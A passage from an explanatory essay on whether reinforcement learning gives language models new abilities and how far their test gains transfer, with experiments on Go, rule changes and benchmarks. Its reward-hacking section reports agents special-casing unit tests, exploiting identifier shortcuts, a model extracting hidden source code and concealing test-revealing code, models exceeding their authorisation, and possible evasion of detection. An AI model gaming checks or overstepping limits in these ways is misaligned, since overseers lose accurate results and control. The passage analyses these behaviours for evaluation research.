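Han and colleagues' second line of evidence comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo. Since the two systems also differed in other ways, Han and colleagues ran their own comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. One program learned by reinforcement learning from scratch. The other first learned to imitate games by the top 100 players, then trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from what it had learned by imitation.

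The program trained from scratch won every game against a version that had only imitated people. Against the version with later reinforcement learning, it won 66% of games with a penalty of 0.1 and 92% with a penalty of 0.5. This is unsurprising, since a strong penalty forces that version to keep playing like its human examples. Han and colleagues acknowledge that both programs could play equally well with no penalty and unlimited training.

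They add that language models need the penalty, because models trained without it tend to produce gibberish that still earns rewards. But R1-Zero, whose rewards came from fixed rules, improved greatly with hardly any penalty.

Go also differs from language in ways that favour learning from scratch. A 9 × 9 board has at most 81 points to play on, and every game produces a winner, even between two programs that play at random, so the first games already provide rewards to learn from. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible strings of ten tokens, and almost none of them answers a given question. Han and colleagues recognise this problem and therefore propose starting with artificial tasks. The rules of Go also contain everything a player needs, whereas a model can't learn what words mean or which facts are true from self-play.

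The Go experiment supports the claim that imitation can hold back later learning when a penalty keeps the program close to what it imitated. It gives little reason to think that a language model would reason better without next-word pretraining. None of these experiments involved training a language model from scratch with rewards alone, and the reward-based pretraining methods described earlier start from models that already predict text.

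A smaller experiment by Han and colleagues is more relevant to language models. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning raised its score on test questions from 89% to 93%. When they first fine-tuned the model on questions with answers but no working, and then used reinforcement learning, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test questions. It had learned to answer immediately, so it no longer wrote the steps that rewards could have reinforced.

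This fits the parity calculation, in which reinforcement learning multiplies the share of long solutions, so the model must already produce some. Training on answers alone can reduce that share almost to zero. But the model that did best had also begun with next-word pretraining, so the harm came from the kind of text used in the extra training. Text with full worked solutions might have had the opposite effect.

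### When each side is right

People who say that reinforcement learning only draws out existing ability are right about problems the base model can already solve within a reasonable number of attempts. Training on these problems makes good solutions more frequent, which can raise a score from chance to 100% without teaching the model a new method. These people are also right that rewards achieve little when none of the model's attempts succeed.

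Those who say reinforcement learning can build new abilities are right about problems just beyond the base model's reach, if the model knows the component skills and sometimes combines them successfully. Practice on these problems can also help it solve deeper ones that the base model almost never solves. The model usually needs to be rewarded specifically for combining the skills, and it may need to have seen a few combinations beforehand.

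Han and colleagues' concern is best supported when a model can predict the training text well by using a shortcut, as it can with bare answers and the graph task. Next-word training can then leave the model without the procedure that reinforcement learning would need. If the text shows the steps often enough for the model to learn them, next-word training enables the model to produce its first correct solutions, which reinforcement learning can then reward and build on.

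The base model's limit may also move during training. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many attempts, then choosing new ones as it improves. If this works over many rounds, the base model's pass@128 shows where reinforcement learning can begin, but not how far it can go.

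## How far gains on tests carry to other work

Reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's score on a type of test. Because few people need a program that solves competition problems, high scores matter mainly as evidence that the model will do well at other work. Training on that type of test weakens the evidence, because it can raise the score by more than it improves the model's other work.

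### The same score before and after practice

Suppose two models each solve 80% of the problems in a programming contest. The first was never trained to solve contest problems. The second solved 50% until its developers trained it on thousands of them, which added 30 points to its contest score and 5 to its score on other programming tasks. If each model scored about as well on other tasks as on contests before any such training, the first should solve about 80% of other tasks and the second about 55%.

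Both models solve 80% of contest problems, so anyone who only wants contest problems solved can ignore the difference between them. The difference matters to people who treat the contest as a sample of programming in general, just as the argument from exam scores relies on an exam being a sample of questions that require reasoning. Once developers have improved a model specifically on the sample, its score there no longer represents how well it does on the rest. Giving every model the same practice makes comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't show how well any of them does at work it hasn't practised.

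A model's average score on a test also doesn't show which questions it will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of R1's 79.8% on the AIME. This figure doesn't show whether R1 will solve a particular AIME problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard, and it is a poor guide to R1's average on other mathematics tests. They propose rating each question on 18 scales for what it requires, such as logical reasoning or scientific knowledge. One scale measures how unusual the question is, since a model may answer a familiar question from memory. On new tests, a method using these ratings predicted success better than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions.

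### Sutskever's two students

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more.

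The first student may be just as talented as the second, and the comparison doesn't show that practice does any harm. But we can't judge the first student's talent from the contest results, because 10,000 hours of practice could explain them without unusual talent. The second student has practiced too little for that to be the explanation. Similarly, a high score from a heavily trained model could reflect either its training on tests or a broader ability.

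Sutskever also suggested how models end up like the first student. Developers used to pretrain on all the text they could get, so they had little to choose. For reinforcement learning, they have to choose environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the results. He had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments, and he thinks these teams take inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the benchmarks they want a new model to look good on.

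One response is to train on more kinds of task. Patel pointed out that if contest practice doesn't teach good judgement about software, developers can add environments that reward it. He also questioned whether next-word training is so different, since it may give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice in many subjects just because the text contains that practice. On this view, next-word training produced general skills because the text was so varied, and reinforcement learning could do the same if it were varied enough. GPT-2 is some evidence for this, since it did passably on many tasks after training on varied web pages.

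In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner writes that many machine learning researchers held a similar view in 2025. They thought that more training on mathematics and code, automatic checks in other subjects, and some spillover between subjects might be enough to make AI extremely capable in every area.

The analogy with next-word training is imperfect because people had already written the web for their own purposes, whereas someone has to build each reinforcement learning environment. In an earlier interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel asked whether developers would need a decade to build environments for every skill. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, called this a question of efficiency. Developers can pay people to break tasks into steps with frequent rewards, or spend more on computation to let the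 model make many more attempts. How many environments they need depends on how much practice on one task helps with another, which researchers can measure.

### New questions and new rules

A model trained on competition mathematics may then be given new competition problems, familiar mathematics with different rules or a different answer format, or questions in another subject, such as medicine. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others.

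Gains on new problems of the same type are well established, but they are often smaller than gains on the practice problems, as in Yue and colleagues' run on 2,000 competition problems.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested how a model handles a card game when a rule changes after training. The model gets four cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the old rule allows 10 + 8 + 4 + 2, but the new one requires something like 2 × 13 − 8/4. The prompt included the rule each time.

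The second task was to follow directions through real streets. The model was trained to choose compass directions such as "northeast", then tested on choosing turns such as "slightly right". Each task had a text version and an image version.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to produce answers in a usable format. They then trained it further on one set of rules, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. The table shows the results under the rules it had not practised. The card game figures are the share of hands solved, and the navigation figures are the share of correct steps.

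| Task under new rules | Before further training | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved all four results, while supervised training worsened them all. But the gains in the card game were small, and even after reinforcement learning the model failed on about 85% of hands under the new rule. In navigation, supervised training lowered the score from 80.8% to 1.3%. So steep a drop suggests that the model may have kept answering with compass directions when only turns were allowed. That would be a serious failure to follow the prompt, but the model might still have been able to find its way. Practice under several rules might have prevented this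 failure.

### New subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of the Qwen3 14B base model only on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. They trained one copy to reproduce a larger Qwen model's solutions, using only those with correct answers. They trained another on the same problems with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

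| Test | Subject | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a document | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
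| MC-TACO | Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Factual accuracy | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Supervised training and reinforcement learning had similar effects on mathematics scores. On the eight other tests, reinforcement learning raised every score, while supervised training lowered six. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency in more than 20 published models, although those models also differed in size, design and training data.

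The researchers think reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised training because it changes the model less. It trains the model on text the model itself has written, while supervised training pushes it towards someone else's writing. Their measurements support this, since token probabilities stayed closer to those of the original model after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so". Supervised training also changed the use of many words that had little to do with the task.

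The positive transfer is less impressive than it looks in the table. On planning, both methods raised the score from about 11% to between 65% and 69%, but much of that gain may have come from learning to format answers as expected. The base model's 10% on CoQA also looks like a formatting problem, because GPT-2 scored 55 on that test in 2019, though on a more lenient measure. On the three remaining reasoning tests, reinforcement learning added 15.1 points in science, 10.9 in programming and 2.6 in medicine. The gain in following instructions was 0.8 points.

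Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each test, they divide the gain by the base model's score, then average these relative gains over a group of tests:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

For the last four tests in the table, the reinforcement learning model's index is 29.3. CoQA contributes nearly nine-tenths of that total, because its rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics can leave other skills intact and that it helps somewhat with science and programming, but it is weak evidence of a large general improvement.

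Zhou and colleagues found a similar division when they compared 15 models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models that write long chains of thought, such as o1 and the distilled versions of R1, did better on logic, mathematics, and questions about what other people know or intend. Some of this advantage may come from writing longer answers, which help with many kinds of question.

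In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 24 groups of business tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group has five practice tasks and five test tasks that combine the same company rules in new ways. The AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) wrote down what they had learned as instructions for later use, and their weights didn't change. Practice raised accuracy on the test tasks by up to 16.44 percentage points. Agents that had studied correct answers improved most reliably within a group, but their instructions sometimes harmed their work in other groups. Instructions from agents that had seen only the scores of their own attempts carried over better to other groups.

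This is analogous to the difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning, but not equivalent, because a written note can fail to carry over for different reasons than a change in weights. The gains within groups partly reflect how the researchers built the benchmark, because they kept only groups in which a trial agent improved by roughly 10 to 30 points after studying the answers. They did not select for transfer between groups, so the transfer result is more informative.

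### GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games

The models in these experiments are small compared with the leading products. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to find out without instructions what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who played the same games.

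According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long records instead of dropping parts of them. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

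TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. It scored 38.3% when it kept its earlier reasoning and a condensed record of the game. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the model was the same in both cases.

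Astra's drop from 99.9% with the adapter to 62.7% with the standard harness is partly due to missing information. It may also be partly a failure to adapt to a new format, because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and the standard harness removes it. Reasoning longer helped with the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at its low setting and 62.7% at its maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

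Astra's score came from games that ARC Prize has not fully released, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation. But the score doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness and in a format the base model could handle. Any difference between Astra's and Sol's scores could also come from differences in size or pretraining data. Developers can practise on the public games or write similar ones, and readers can't tell from the score how much of this OpenAI did. ARC Prize says that it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence, and that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

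### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems offer better protection against leaked answers. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of 68 problems that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

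Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models on 68 problems. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more, each costing more than $300. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in only one of three. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems produced no solutions.

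A model whose training data ended before August 2026 can't have memorised the solutions, because nobody knew any. It could still have learned relevant methods from published papers, and the agents could consult an offline collection of 476,000 papers. The result therefore shows that Astra can combine known methods in ways that mathematicians had not managed for these problems.

The 3% score probably understates how many of these problems AI can solve. Translating a proof into Lean can take enormous effort. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof for another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month.

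Results on these problems don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because Epoch AI tested finished products, not the base models behind them. Lean's automatic check is also the kind of signal that RLVR needs, so developers can give a model extensive practice in writing Lean proofs without including any of these 68 problems. Although the solved problems are new, the models may have had a lot of practice at this type of task.

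### Reward hacking

Practice with rewards can also teach a model to exploit the checker, earning the reward without doing what the task intended. This is called reward hacking. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the checker runs two unit tests, which compare the program's output with the correct result for the lists (3, 1, 2) and (5, 4). A program with no sorting code can pass by returning (1, 2, 3) for the first and (4, 5) for the second, which programmers call special-casing. The program earns the full reward but fails on almost every other list.

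Douglas told Patel in 2025 that models write expected test values into their programs if they can work out what the tests check, and that some look for the tests in stored files. GRPO would strongly reinforce writing in the expected values if honest solutions were rare, just as it reinforces rare correct answers. Adding tests and hiding them better makes this kind of cheating harder, but for a model that has learned to look for the checker, it also increases the incentive to search.

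In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often finished agents take another kind of shortcut. They gave seven agents data and asked them to write programs that make predictions. In one task, each record had an identifier, such as a user or device ID, and the same identifiers appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could raise its public score by looking up each identifier's earlier results, but this didn't help on a hidden test with new identifiers.

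Two language models judged each run, and on average they found that the agent had exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Explicitly warning agents against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The researchers had told some agents only to improve the public score, so one could defend those agents. In the runs that both judges counted as cheating, most agents had named the shortcut or questioned their method. The study shows that the habit is common in finished products, but it did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it does not show where the habit came from.

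### How cheating affects the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking also makes test results hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task the model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. Sol's intermediate submissions also contained concealed code that could reveal the hidden tests.

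| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

None of these methods measures ability well. Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks on which the estimate depends. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

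METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol cheated, because hidden misbehaviour would be harder to detect. It warns that if later models appear to behave much better, they may have learned to avoid detection.

This warning applies to a later OpenAI test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That may be a real improvement, but the test was OpenAI's own, and a single test can't show whether a model respects limits or just recognises when someone is testing it.

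### Work without an automatic check

RLVR is easiest to use on tasks where a program can readily score each attempt. Toner points out that this differs from having a definite answer. Whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical is a factual question, but someone has to run an experiment to answer it. A request for a poem has no single right answer, but a program can easily check whether the poem has fourteen lines and avoids the letter "e". Developers could therefore use RLVR more easily to teach the rules of such a poem than to teach the chemistry, but that training wouldn't teach the model to write a good poem.

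Developers can use another language model as the judge. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it. For example, a person with no talent for design can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. A model might therefore give useful scores for work it couldn't do itself. But the judge's preferences may not match what matters, and training may then teach the model to earn high scores from the judge instead of doing good work. DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards for this reason.

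Developers can also hope that skills learned on checkable problems will carry over. Toner mentions noticing mistakes, going back and dividing a problem into parts, which are useful far beyond mathematics. She expected developers to find automatic checks for only a small part of the work people want AI to do, and thought models would then need much smaller sets of selected examples to become excellent at many other tasks. She was unsure how specific those examples would have to be. One set might cover the work of a personal assistant, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and arranging meetings.

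The transfer experiments mostly don't show how far gains on tests carry to other work, because the researchers had to use tests they could score. Huan and colleagues tested whether mathematics practice affects answers to medical questions with an answer key, but not whether it improves advice to a patient. Someone would have to judge that advice, and people can be poor judges. Douglas noted that they tend to prefer longer answers. He also thought AI was likely to contribute to a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel, because scientific work offers more opportunities to check progress.

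### Evidence from practical work

Sutskever told Patel that the economic effects of AI seemed to lag far behind its test scores. He gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Narrow training could explain this, but slow economic effects alone are weak evidence for it. Companies need time to adopt new tools, and many jobs depend on information that a model doesn't have. He also said this in November 2025, before most of the models discussed here existed.

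In software, test scores have risen quickly, though OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that leaked tasks and faulty tests can distort them. Douglas predicted in mid-2025 that within about a year agents would do close to a day's work for a junior engineer. METR's strictest estimate is that GPT-5.6 Sol can do tasks that take people about 11 hours, which seems to support his prediction. But Sol fails half the tasks of that length, and passing a scorer, as METR's tasks require, is not enough for a company's software, which must also be easy for other people to maintain.

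Progress also varies between fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but scored 164 on the corresponding software index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The difference can't be traced to reinforcement learning, but it shows that the best model in one field with checkable answers may not be the best in another.

Mathematics provides the clearest signs so far that high scores can lead to useful work. A solution to an open problem is valuable however much the model has practised. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of this rise may be due to authors becoming more willing to mention AI. Mathematics is also unusually close to what the models practise,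 so these results are weak evidence of how useful models are in fields where answers are harder to check.
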